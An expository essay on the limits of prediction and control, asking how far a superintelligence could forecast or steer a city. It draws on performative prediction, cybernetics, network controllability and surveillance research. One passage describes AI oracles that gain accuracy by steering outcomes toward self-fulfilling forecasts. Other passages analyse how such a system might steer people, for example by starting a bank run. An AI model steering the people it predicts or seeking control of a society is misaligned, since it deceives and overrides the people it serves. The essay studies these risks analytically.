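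Machine learning has the same problem, because developers retrain a model on data that the previous version influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough. At each round, the distance to the stable model shrinks at least by the factor

εβ/γ

as long as this is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and β and γ describe how the measure of error depends on the data and on the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such results to a large class of algorithms that learn round by round. They suit a planner who forecasts traffic every morning much better than one who has three polls left before a referendum.

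It also matters whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If all depositors are trackers and believe the forecaster, a prediction that they will leave their money in the bank comes true, but so does a prediction that they will withdraw it. The forecaster therefore decides whether the bank survives by choosing which prediction to make.

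### The Lucas critique

A government can change what it is trying to predict without publishing a forecast, because people also respond to its policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that these responses made the statistical models of his time unreliable guides to new policies. The relationships in the models came from people's behaviour under the old policy, and that behaviour depended on what people expected.

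Suppose that unemployment in a country, in percent, follows the rule

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical country where inflation is usually 2 percent, people expect 2 percent. In years when it happens to reach 4 percent, unemployment falls from 6 percent to 5 percent. An official who finds this pattern in decades of records might recommend keeping inflation at 4 percent permanently. But people would come to expect 4 percent, unemployment would return to 6 percent, and the country would be left with higher inflation.

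More records of the old policy would not have warned the official. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which he expected to change less than their habits when policy changed. A superintelligence might do this far better than economists have. It could also try a policy in one town first, although people may react differently if they know the policy is temporary.

### When shifting behaviour pays better than forecasting it

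A predictor whose predictions affect people can reduce its errors in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. They split the error of a new model as follows:

error after deployment = error on today's data + change in error because people respond to the model

Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the second by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the data it has brought about. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower error after people had responded to that other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the resulting data never give a reason to change them, even when a better model exists.

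Perdomo gives an example in which the gap is very large. A forecaster publishes the chance of a bus strike, and the union follows the forecast closely. If the published chance is 50 percent or less, the real chance is one percentage point higher, and otherwise it is one point lower. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, no better than forecasting a fair coin toss. A forecaster who announces that there will certainly be no strike makes the real chance 1 percent and has an average squared error of 0.01. So a forecaster paid only for accuracy does best by making the outcome nearly certain, and it gains as much by causing the strike as by preventing it.

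AI safety researchers have considered this problem for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explained that such a system gains points both by becoming more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, so scores that normally reward honesty can reward a dishonest answer. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study a training method that gives the system no credit for its effect on the outcome, which leads to forecasts that match the outcome they help bring about. But when several different forecasts would each come true if given, as with the bank, the method doesn't determine which one the system will give.

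How much a predictor can gain by steering depends on its position as well as its intelligence. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, measures this by the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause with any action open to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate it for Google and a website that compares prices. They suppose that 80 percent of the site's search visitors come from Google, and that 70 percent of these come while the site ranks first or second. In experiments, consistently moving a result down cut the clicks on the top position by as much as 66 percent, and they reduce this by a fifth to be cautious:

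0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Google could then divert about 30 percent of the site's traffic. In the simple model in *Performative Power*, a monopoly has the most power to steer people, and personalising its predictions increases that power. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. So a system that gave everyone in our city their news, directions and credit ratings could gain a lot from steering them, but even a brilliant forecaster would have little to gain with only a handful of readers.

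### People who want to be unpredictable

Some people would lose if anyone predicted them correctly. The simplest model of their situation is the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the evader wins if they differ. If the evader chooses heads with probability q and the predictor with probability g, the predictor wins with probability

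gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever g is, so a predictor that can't see or influence the evader's coin can't raise its score with more intelligence or data. If the evader chooses heads 60 percent of the time, the formula becomes 0.4 + 0.2g, so the predictor should always choose heads and will win 60 percent of the time. But an evader who noticed this would switch to tails and win, so the only stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

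An evader who chooses heads and tails equally often can still be predictable. If they switch after 60 percent of their turns, a predictor who always bets on a switch wins 60 percent of the time.

People who try to be random tend to switch too often. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines that looked for such patterns and won more than half their games of matching pennies against people. Practice and high stakes seem to help. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players divided their serves between left and right about as game theory predicts, but still switched sides too often. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied more than a thousand penalty kicks in professional football and found the players' choices close to random.

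People can also avoid prediction by letting a random device choose for them, as the philosopher Michael Scriven recommended in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). If the device picks evenly among n options, the predictor can expect to be right only 1/n of the time. Dice are predictable in principle, but a quantum device is not, on the usual view of quantum theory.

Choosing at random can hide which option someone will take, but it doesn't make the options any better. Suppose a smuggler can bring cigarettes into our city over the main bridge, which earns him 10 if nobody stops him, or by boat, which earns him 6. A customs officer can search only one route at a time, and the smuggler earns nothing if she picks his. His best plan is to choose at random, taking the bridge three times in eight, which earns him 3.75 on average whichever route she searches. If she also chooses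 at random and searches the bridge five times in eight, he can't do better than that. She has then cut his average income per trip from 10 to 3.75, even though she can't predict which route he will take.

### How much of social life is like this

Scriven thought that in cards, business, love and war, people often care more about proving a predictor wrong than about what they choose. Tax inspections, police patrols and secret bids also resemble matching pennies. Most everyday dealings don't, if Turchin is right that people benefit from being predictable in them. A baker who opened at random hours would lose her customers. The contests may still be disproportionately important, because a superintelligence trying to control society would face them when people tried to stop it.

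Randomising is also a poor defence for voters. Someone who tosses a coin in the polling booth makes their vote unpredictable, but gives up the chance to vote according to their preferences. If the whole city did this, anyone could forecast a near tie.

Many of a superintelligence's opponents would have AI systems of their own. These would help little in matching pennies, because a player who flips a fair coin is already completely protected. AI would help more by showing people which of their habits make them predictable. It would also create a new danger, because someone with a copy of an opponent's AI could run it to see what it would recommend, unless the recommendation also depended on random numbers that the opponent kept secret.

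Most contests depend on more than predicting the opponent. Someone who picks chess moves at random is very hard to predict but still loses to a good player. AI advisers would therefore help weaker parties mainly by finding better options, and only if the advisers weren't too far behind the superintelligence in ability.

People can also act together against a predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on how a group that makes up a fraction α of a platform's users could change its data in a coordinated way, so that the platform learns from the mixture

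α × coordinated data + (1 − α) × ordinary data

For example, music fans could use this to get little-known artists more exposure. The larger α is, the more the group can influence what the platform predicts.

A public forecaster might push its subjects towards randomness. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who each chose the best response to the same well-calibrated public predictions. Over time their play approached a mixture of Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose at random, so the forecasts would often be close to 50 percent, which would be accurate but wouldn't help either player.

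### The contrary agent

Scriven went on to argue that some choices would be unpredictable even without a randomiser:

1. A contrary person wants above all to do something other than what the predictor expects.
2. This person knows all the information that the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before choosing.
3. If the information implied that they would make a particular choice, they would find this out and choose differently.
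4. So the information implies either a false prediction or none.

The predictor gains nothing by expecting the opposite of its first answer, because the contrary person can duplicate that step too. A third party who knew what the predictor expected could rule out that choice, but with many options would still know little about which one the person will take.

The philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson found a hidden premise. According to Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the argument works only if the predictor and the contrary person can both finish their calculations. But the amount that each has to do depends on how much the other does. Suppose that the predictor has to simulate all of the person's steps and then take one more, while the person has to duplicate all of the predictor's steps and then take one more. If the predictor can take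 P steps and the person A steps, both finish only if

P ≥ A + 1 and A ≥ P + 1

which is impossible. If the predictor has more steps available, it finishes and the person never learns the prediction. If the person has more, the predictor can only guess.

Scriven could instead suppose that the person has no limit. Lewis and Richardson reply that two unlimited opponents would have to calculate forever, each waiting for the other to finish, and that endless calculation is impossible even in principle. Their reply replaces essential unpredictability with a contest over who can calculate more, which a superintelligence would normally win against an unaided person.

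### Three more arguments from self-reference

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that future discoveries make history unpredictable. His argument rests on the claim that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results, because to do so it would already have to have them. For example, a physicist can't announce today a theory that she will first think of next year.

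Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that the human brain can never fully explain itself, because a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies. Counting possible states gives the claim about classifiers some support. A machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states. The machine and a separate on/off switch together have twice as many, so the machine can't have a separate state for each of these.

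The argument applies only to classifications that keep every detail, so coarse ones like those of the cellular automata are still possible. A system can also contain a complete description of its own design, since programmers have written programs that print their own code. But it can't keep a separate record of its whole current state along with everything around it.

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved limits on inference that hold whatever the laws of physics are, even in a universe without chaos or quantum mechanics. He treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device", which answers questions about the world. Every such device has some question it can't always answer correctly. The simplest example is whether its answer to this very question will be "no".

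*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also sets out a second theorem, that two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if people can choose the devices' questions independently. Suppose someone asks machine A whether B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so A and B cannot both be right. Wolpert also proved that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his equivalent of a computer that can run any program.

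These theorems are completely general, but they rule out very little. They show that every device has some question it can't answer correctly, which may not be a question anyone needs answered. A machine that can't predict how it will answer a trick question about itself may still forecast a referendum very well.

### Outside the society and inside it

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor that stands outside the universe from one that is part of it, and note that Popper made a similar distinction in 1950. We can apply the same distinction to a society. Suppose that a superintelligence has far more memory and computing power than all the people in our city together. The self-reference arguments hardly restrict it while it only watches, but they return once it begins to act:

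| Argument | If the superintelligence only watches | If it also acts |
|---|---|---|
| Popper on knowledge | It can foresee discoveries that it has already made itself | Its own next discoveries will change the city, and it doesn't have them yet |
| Hayek on classification | It can hold a very detailed model of the people | A complete model of the city would have to include the superintelligence |
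| Scriven's contrary agent | It can outcalculate any person and keep the answer secret | People can infer what it expects from what it does |
| Wolpert on mutual inference | It can predict people who can't predict it | It and an equally capable rival can't both reliably predict each other |

A fair randomiser defeats a superintelligence's predictions whether it is only observing society or also controlling it. The Lucas critique applies whenever somebody changes policy, so an observer has to deal only with other people's changes, while a controller also has to deal with its own.

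No real machine would be entirely outside the society it studied. It would use electricity, somebody would own it or try to switch it off, and people who knew it was watching might behave differently. But a system that kept its forecasts secret would be close to an outside observer for most purposes, just as a pollster who never publishes has almost no effect on a vote.

A superintelligence that acts would have one advantage over an observer, because it doesn't need to predict its own decisions to plan. It can choose an action and work out how people would respond to it. If they respond gradually, it may be able to find a plan that still works after they have reacted, much as our pollster found the forecast of 54 percent. It can also choose plans that would work whatever it discovers next year.

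A superintelligence would find it harder to keep its predictions secret if it acted on them. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent never says he expects another accident, but the driver infers it from the refusal, takes more care and may prove him wrong. In our city, a superintelligence that wanted a yes vote might keep its forecast to itself and spend heavily in the ten neighbourhoods where it expected the closest results. The no campaign could watch where the money went and send its volunteers there.

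## How much a controller needs to know

A campaign trying to win the referendum has to guess what its opponents will do, but some controllers don't have to guess. A thermostat can keep a house at twenty degrees through a storm without a forecast, because it only compares the temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

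### Acting with and without looking

Open-loop control means acting on a plan fixed in advance. Closed-loop control, or feedback, means repeatedly observing the result and correcting it. Suppose a house loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. An owner who expects it to be 5 degrees outside can set the heater to 1,500 watts and leave, and if the forecast is right, the house will settle at 20 degrees. If it is −5 outside instead, the house will settle at 10.

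A thermostat with a 3,000-watt heater would hold the house at twenty degrees in both cases. The only information it needs is whether the room is too cold, which is one bit at a time. At −15 outside, it would fail even with a better thermometer, because the house would need 3,500 watts.

The weakness of feedback is that the controller reacts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), explained this with a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby thought the second method was better, since a controller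 that waits for errors can never remove all of them.

But acting on the cause takes more knowledge. A mayor who hears that a storm is coming can send flour over the main bridge in advance, but only if she knows that storms close the bridge. A shop that reorders when its stock runs low will sometimes run a little short, but it can cope with causes nobody has thought of.

### Enough responses

Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. He thought of regulation as stopping the variety in outside disturbances from reaching the thing being regulated. If we test two heated water baths on a day of changing weather, we can't tell from the better bath's temperature record what the weather was. A tortoise's shell stops variety passively, in the same way for every blow, while a fencer without armour has to watch each thrust and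 parry it differently.

Ashby's law applies to the fencer's method. He imagined a game in which a disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. For bread in our city, part of the table might be:

| Disturbance | Reroute lorries | Import flour | Start generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closes | Full shelves | No deliveries | No deliveries |
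| Harvest fails | No flour | Full shelves | No flour |
| Power cut | Cold ovens | Cold ovens | Full shelves |

With all three responses, the regulator can always keep the shelves full. If it has no generators, a power cut leaves the ovens cold, so there are two possible outcomes instead of one. If it can only reroute lorries, there are three. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, then r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes. Taking logarithms gives the law of requisite variety:

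V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits. With 1,024 disturbances (10 bits) and 16 responses (4 bits), there will be at least 64 outcomes (6 bits).

Buffers reduce the number of responses a regulator needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for them by subtracting another term, K, from the right-hand side. If every bakery kept two weeks of flour, a closed bridge, a late harvest or a drivers' strike would do no harm during that time. If such stocks made all but 16 of the 1,024 disturbances harmless, K would be 6 bits, and 16 responses could be enough.

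The law follows from counting, so it holds for a superintelligence too, whatever it invents. A mind that controls only two traffic lights, each red or green, has only four possible responses, however clever it is. But V_D counts only disturbances that would change the outcome the regulator is trying to control, so the law doesn't show that society is too varied to control. If that outcome is the supply of bread, for example, V_D leaves out what a million residents wear, read and say, because none of it affects the supply.

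### Whether a controller must contain a model

Conant and Ashby's title claims that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Their theorem is much weaker than the claim that a regulator needs a detailed internal picture of the system, so it doesn't show that controlling a society well requires understanding it first.

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way:

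R = h(S)

for some function h. To see why, suppose that a regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could always choose the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread and H(Z) would be lower, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the choice between them makes no difference, and the simplest regulator sticks to one.

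The "model" is just the function h. A thermostat's h has two entries, heating on when the room is cold and heating off when it is warm.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper's claim is false if a "model" means a reconstruction of the system. A device that copied the system's state as its response would count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly. Even after some repairs, the theorem shows only that a good regulator acts as if it had worked out the state first, whatever happens inside it. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the result correct but trivial, and Alfred Harwood notes in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) that people still disagree about whether the paper proves what its title says.

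Researchers have also built many simple lifelike agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates, though on their account the observer supplies that interpretation.

Wentworth also proved a version of the theorem in which the controller does need an internal model. This version assumes that the controller makes the best possible decisions, that its information arrives in at least two stages, that it has a reason to store as little of the early information as possible, and that the later information determines which of many possible tasks it faces.

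Suppose our planner takes a census in January and finds out only in June whether it will face a flood, an epidemic or a bank run. It has to keep everything in the census that might matter for any of them. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest record that is sufficient contains the probability of every possible state of the city, given the census. A planner that will only ever restock shops can throw most of the census away. So a superintelligence could pursue one modest goal while knowing very little about a society, but it would need something close to real understanding to be ready for any goal.

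### What a bit of observation is worth

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos described intelligence as funnelling probability towards intended outcomes. Entropy gives a way to measure this, because a controller that reliably brings about one outcome leaves little uncertainty about what will happen. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

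ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system.

Suppose our city has ten level crossings and each barrier is up or down with equal odds, so their arrangement has 10 bits of entropy. A controller wants them all down, but its only button for each barrier reverses the barrier's position. If it can't see any barriers, pressing the buttons doesn't reduce the entropy. If it can see three, it can make sure those three are down, which leaves 7 bits. If it had buttons that lowered a barrier whatever its position, it could close all ten crossings without seeing any of them. A controller therefore needs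 observation only to the extent that it lacks actions that work from every starting point.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares the two kinds of control to earplugs, which block noise without any information about it, and noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. It also describes a game where a computer picks five random bits and a player tries to match them. The computer outputs five zeros if the player succeeds, and otherwise outputs the bits it picked. A player who sees two of the bits can reduce the entropy of the output only from 5 bits to 4.63, but one who sees all five can reduce it to zero. Seeing each of the last three bits therefore reduces the entropy by about one and a half bits on average, so the bound holds for the total but not for every additional bit.

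A few bits can have a large effect if they are the right ones. A thief who learns a six-digit code, about 20 bits, can empty a vault whatever it contains. This doesn't break the bound, because ΔH_open is the best blind result from any starting situation, including one where the thief's first guess is right. If a society protects its banks and power stations with short codes, a superintelligence has many such bits to learn.

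Feedback also makes chaos much easier to deal with. In the earlier example of traffic on the main bridge, errors doubled every ten minutes, which adds one bit of uncertainty each time. Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that to keep the traffic speed within a fixed range, a controller has to learn at least one bit every ten minutes, or 144 bits a day. Forecasting the speed a day ahead would take the same 144 bits as extra precision in the first measurement, or about 43 more decimal places. No instrument can provide that, but any roadside sensor can provide one bit every ten minutes. The 144 bits are a minimum for a single variable, and the controller also needs some way to influence the traffic.

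A controller can keep entropy low and still fail. A heating system stuck at five degrees, for example, leaves little uncertainty about the temperature but keeps the room too cold. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, so that some errors can count as worse than others.

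Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), separates two requirements. A system is perfectly observable if no two of its states look the same to the controller, and perfectly controllable if, for any two states, some action is certain to move the system from the first to the second. Our voters meet neither requirement. Two people who tell a pollster the same thing may vote differently, and the same advertisement may persuade one person and annoy the next.

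### Steering through a few people

A controller might not have to influence everyone directly, because people influence one another. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many members of a network a controller must act on directly to bring the whole network into any chosen state. They called these members driver nodes. Their model is linear, meaning each node responds to a weighted sum of the nodes that influence it.

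Suppose Anna repeats each rumour to Ben the next day, Ben repeats it to Carla the day after, and Carla to Dan. By telling Anna four different rumours on four successive days, a controller can choose which one each of the four repeats on the last day. Anna is the only driver node. If Anna instead talks to the other three directly, they always repeat the same rumour, so a controller that wants them to repeat three different ones has to talk to two of them as well as to Anna.

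The general rule is to select as many links as possible without selecting two that start at the same node or two that end at the same node. Any node with no selected link leading to it must be a driver, so the number of drivers is

N_D = max(N − M, 1)

where N is the number of nodes and M is the largest number of links that can be selected. The chain has M = 3 and needs one driver. When Anna talks to everyone, M = 1 and the network needs three.

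Liu and his co-authors applied the rule to dozens of real networks. Networks of genes that regulate one another needed about 80 percent of their nodes as drivers. Several social networks were among those that needed the smallest shares, and Liu and his co-authors suggested that a few individuals could in principle control the whole system. Some networks of colleagues needed only a few percent, but some online networks of trust needed much more. Drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes. In our city, one percent would still be 10,000 people.

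The count depends heavily on an assumption about the nodes. Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that most real nodes also change by themselves, as when someone gradually forgets what they heard. If they do so at different rates, a single control signal can be enough for a whole network in this kind of model, whatever its shape. But the required signal may be absurdly strong. Suppose that every week Ben keeps half of his opinion from the week before, Carla keeps 40 percent of hers, and both add whatever Anna tells them. Both start at 0, and a controller wants Ben at +1 and Carla at −1 after two weeks. Anna has to say +20 in the first week and −9 in the second:

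Ben: 0.5 × 20 − 9 = 1

Carla: 0.4 × 20 − 9 = −1

If Carla keeps 49 percent of her opinion, so that she and Ben are almost alike, Anna has to say +200 and then −99. Control theorists measure this effort, which they call "energy", by adding up the squares of the signals. Here it rises from 481 to 49,801. Fabio Pasqualetti, Sandro Zampieri and Francesco Bullo proved in 2014 that for one class of stable networks, the energy grows exponentially with the size of the network when the number of drivers is fixed.

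People aren't linear nodes either. After the first week in the example, Ben and Carla would both have to be twenty times as enthusiastic as the controller wants Ben to end up. Real people would have stopped listening to Anna by then, or started listening to someone else. So the finding about social networks is weak evidence that a few well-chosen people could steer a city.

The count can also exaggerate how hard control is, because few controllers want to be able to reach every possible state. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by adding just four genes. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert cited such results to dispute the figure of 80 percent. A cell has a few stable states, and a push in roughly the right direction can be enough to move it from one to another. Some social changes may work the same way. A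 controller that wanted to close a bank would not have to direct each depositor if it could start a run.

### Old measurements and slow responses

Feedback fails if it comes too late. Suppose a shop normally holds 100 sacks of flour, and its regular deliveries match its sales. A busy day leaves it with 70. Every evening the manager orders enough extra flour to make up the full shortfall, but each order takes three days to arrive. The manager orders 30 sacks on each of the first three evenings, so by the fifth day the shop has 160. The manager then cuts the regular deliveries, again for several days too long, and the shop runs out on the tenth day.

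Ordering only a tenth of the shortfall each evening would prevent this, but the stock would recover slowly. The manager could also keep a list of the flour already on its way, which is a small model of the supply chain, and order the 30 sacks only once. Delay therefore makes some prediction necessary again, because the controller has to act on the situation that will exist when its action takes effect. For traffic on the bridge, half-hour-old information has eight times the error of fresh information.

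Shop tills record bread sales within seconds. A good opinion poll takes several days, and even if everyone answers honestly, a random sample of a thousand voters has a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. Some policies, such as a new school curriculum, take decades to show results, so feedback can hardly help.

### Many small controllers

Ashby's law requires enough responses in total, but no single person or office has to hold them all. Suppose each of our city's 500 food shops has one of ten possible problems on a given day, such as a broken fridge or a sick cashier. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for a central office to plan for one by one. But 500 managers who each know ten remedies can deal with all of them. The central office then has to set the targets and handle problems that affect many shops at once, such as the closed bridge.

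The managers must share the centre's goals, or at least gain from achieving them. Fernández-Villaverde considered this incentive problem the most serious barrier to planning. Sensible local corrections can also add up to a bad result. If flour is scarce and every manager orders extra to be safe, the shortage gets worse.

A superintelligence could put copies of itself in charge of the shops. The copies would probably share its goals more closely than human managers would, and they could process local data without sending it to the centre. But each copy would still need sensors and some way to move sacks of flour. If the superintelligence delegated decisions to people instead, it would have to accept, as human governments do, that the details would differ from what it would have chosen.

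### Three goals for one city

How much a controller has to learn depends mainly on how many separate things it wants to determine, since greater precision about any one of them is cheap. These are rough figures for our city:

| Goal | Uncertainty to remove |
|---|---|
| Yes wins the referendum | 1 bit, once |
| Yes gets an exact number of votes | 20 bits, once |
| Every product is in stock in every shop | 5 million bits a day |
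| Everyone is in a chosen place every hour | 19 million bits a day |
| Everyone says exactly the chosen words | 100 billion bits a day |

The first three figures are upper limits. The third is one bit for each of 10,000 products in 500 shops, since each product is either in stock or not. The fourth uses the 0.8 bits an hour that Song and colleagues found in phone records. The last is based on an assumption that each person speaks 16,000 words a day, at six bits a word.

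Feeding the city involves millions of bits, but it is the easiest of the three kinds of goal. Nearly all the information stays in the shops, and the controller can correct its mistakes daily. Most people also want to help, because they want to eat. Many different patterns of delivery would work equally well, so it doesn't matter which lorry goes where.

Winning the referendum counts as only one bit of control, yet it may be a much harder task. Touchette and Lloyd's bound sets a minimum so low here that it hardly restricts anyone, but the controller also needs to know which actions change votes, and it gets only one attempt. It can make up for some ignorance with power. If its estimate of the yes share has a typical error of five points, a campaign that aims for 51 percent will win about 58 percent of the time, and one that aims for 55 percent will win about 84 percent of the time. If better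 polling reduced the error to two points, a target of only 52 percent would give the same 84 percent chance of winning.

Determining everyone's daily actions is a different kind of task. A hundred billion bits would fit on a phone, but the controller would have to notice each departure from the plan as it happened and have an effective response ready for each person, many times a day, even for people trying to evade it. Neither a stock of flour nor averaging over many people would compensate for the controller's mistakes, because every mistake would count. It could lock everyone in their homes, which would remove most of the uncertainty about where people are without observing anyone, but it would then also have to deliver their food.

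## Making society easier to steer

A ruler who can't keep track of a society can rearrange it to make it easier to track. This is a common method, and locking everyone in their homes is an extreme version of it. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), used the word legibility for how well a central authority can record and read a society. Surnames, street addresses, standard weights and identity numbers make a society more legible, and so would a smaller choice of food. Keeping 10,000 products in stock in our city's 500 shops takes up to five million bits a day, but with only 100 products it would take at most 50,000.

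A ruler can also leave people's lives as they are and watch them more closely, or persuade them to want what the ruler wants.

### A forest that could be counted

Scott begins with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Villagers grazed animals in them, gathered firewood and medicinal plants, and made charcoal. The treasury wanted revenue from timber, but its officials didn't know how much timber there was, so foresters began to measure it. In one method, assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk. They knew how many nails of each colour they had started with, so they could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over. Foresters then used tables to convert sizes into volumes of wood.

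Next, the foresters made the forest match the tables. According to *Book Review* (Alexander, 2017), they cleared the old forests and planted Norway spruce, the species that produced timber fastest, in an evenly spaced grid. All the trees in a stand were now the same age and species, so a forester could estimate the yield of a whole stand from a small plot, plan harvests decades ahead, and give unskilled crews simple instructions for felling.

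The first generation of spruce grew very well, but the second did not. *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, an essay on the book, puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent, a figure Scott took from a German forester. The first trees had lived on soil that the mixed forest had built up, and pure spruce did not renew it. Storms and insects also did more damage where every tree had the same weaknesses. Foresters had cleared away the dead wood and undergrowth where birds and insects lived, so they later put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren look after ant colonies. In terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, the old forest had contained many responses to pests and storms, and the foresters had removed them.

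Scott called the kind of knowledge that the foresters ignored "metis". *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post on the book, explains it as people's practical knowledge of their own surroundings. Villagers knew what grew where and what it was good for, but the foresters' tables didn't record this. Asking the villagers might not have saved the spruce, because nobody at the time fully understood the soil, but it would have shown how much else the forest supplied.

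The plantations were not a complete failure for the treasury. If an old forest gave four cubic metres of saleable timber per hectare a year and the first spruce gave ten, a 25 percent loss would still leave seven and a half.

### Whether an abler planner would plant spruce

A superintelligence would have less need to simplify. The foresters wanted identical trees partly because they could count only a few types. A machine could leave the forest mixed and keep a separate record for every tree. At 1,000 bits each, the records of ten million trees would take up 1.25 gigabytes.

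Learning how the soil worked would be harder. Spruce takes about eighty years to reach harvest, so the foresters' mistake took roughly a century to become clear. A superintelligence could compare existing forests of different ages and run small experiments on soil, but it would have to wait decades for the full result, as it would with a new school curriculum.

Even with perfect foresight, a treasury that needed money soon might still have planted spruce. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a loss of 1,000 thalers at the second harvest, 160 years after planting, equals a loss of less than two thalers on the day of planting.

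The treasury was not trying to provide the villagers with grazing or firewood, so by its own aims their losses were not a mistake. A superintelligence that wanted only timber would also take these things away, knowing exactly what it was taking. Greater ability helps a planner avoid results it would regret, but doesn't make it care about anything beyond its goals.

Scott similarly judged that Soviet collective farms were bad at producing food but made it much easier for the state to seize grain and control the countryside than it had been when millions of households farmed their own land. A scheme can therefore damage what it was supposed to improve and still give the ruler more control.

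According to the passage quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge*, legibility makes large-scale social engineering possible, and an ideology of redesigning society by science makes rulers want it. The worst cases also need an authoritarian state determined to act and a civil society too weak to resist. An AI could provide the legibility, and its goals might replace the ideology. People's ability to resist would depend partly on how they had organised themselves beforehand. German villagers kept grazing animals and stealing wood in the new forests, so the foresters never fully carried out their plans.

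People also adapt to whatever their rulers measure. French officials once taxed houses by counting doors and windows, which was much easier than measuring the rooms. The count was a good guide to a house's size until people started building houses with fewer openings. A ruler that scanned every room instead would get better data, but people would then have a reason to hide whatever the scan measured.

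### Cameras and unrest in China

Surveillance can show a ruler what people do without first making them all behave alike. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition has helped the Chinese government control unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

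Local agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. At the paper's averages, about 18 more events led to roughly 0.7 more contracts. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Those that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

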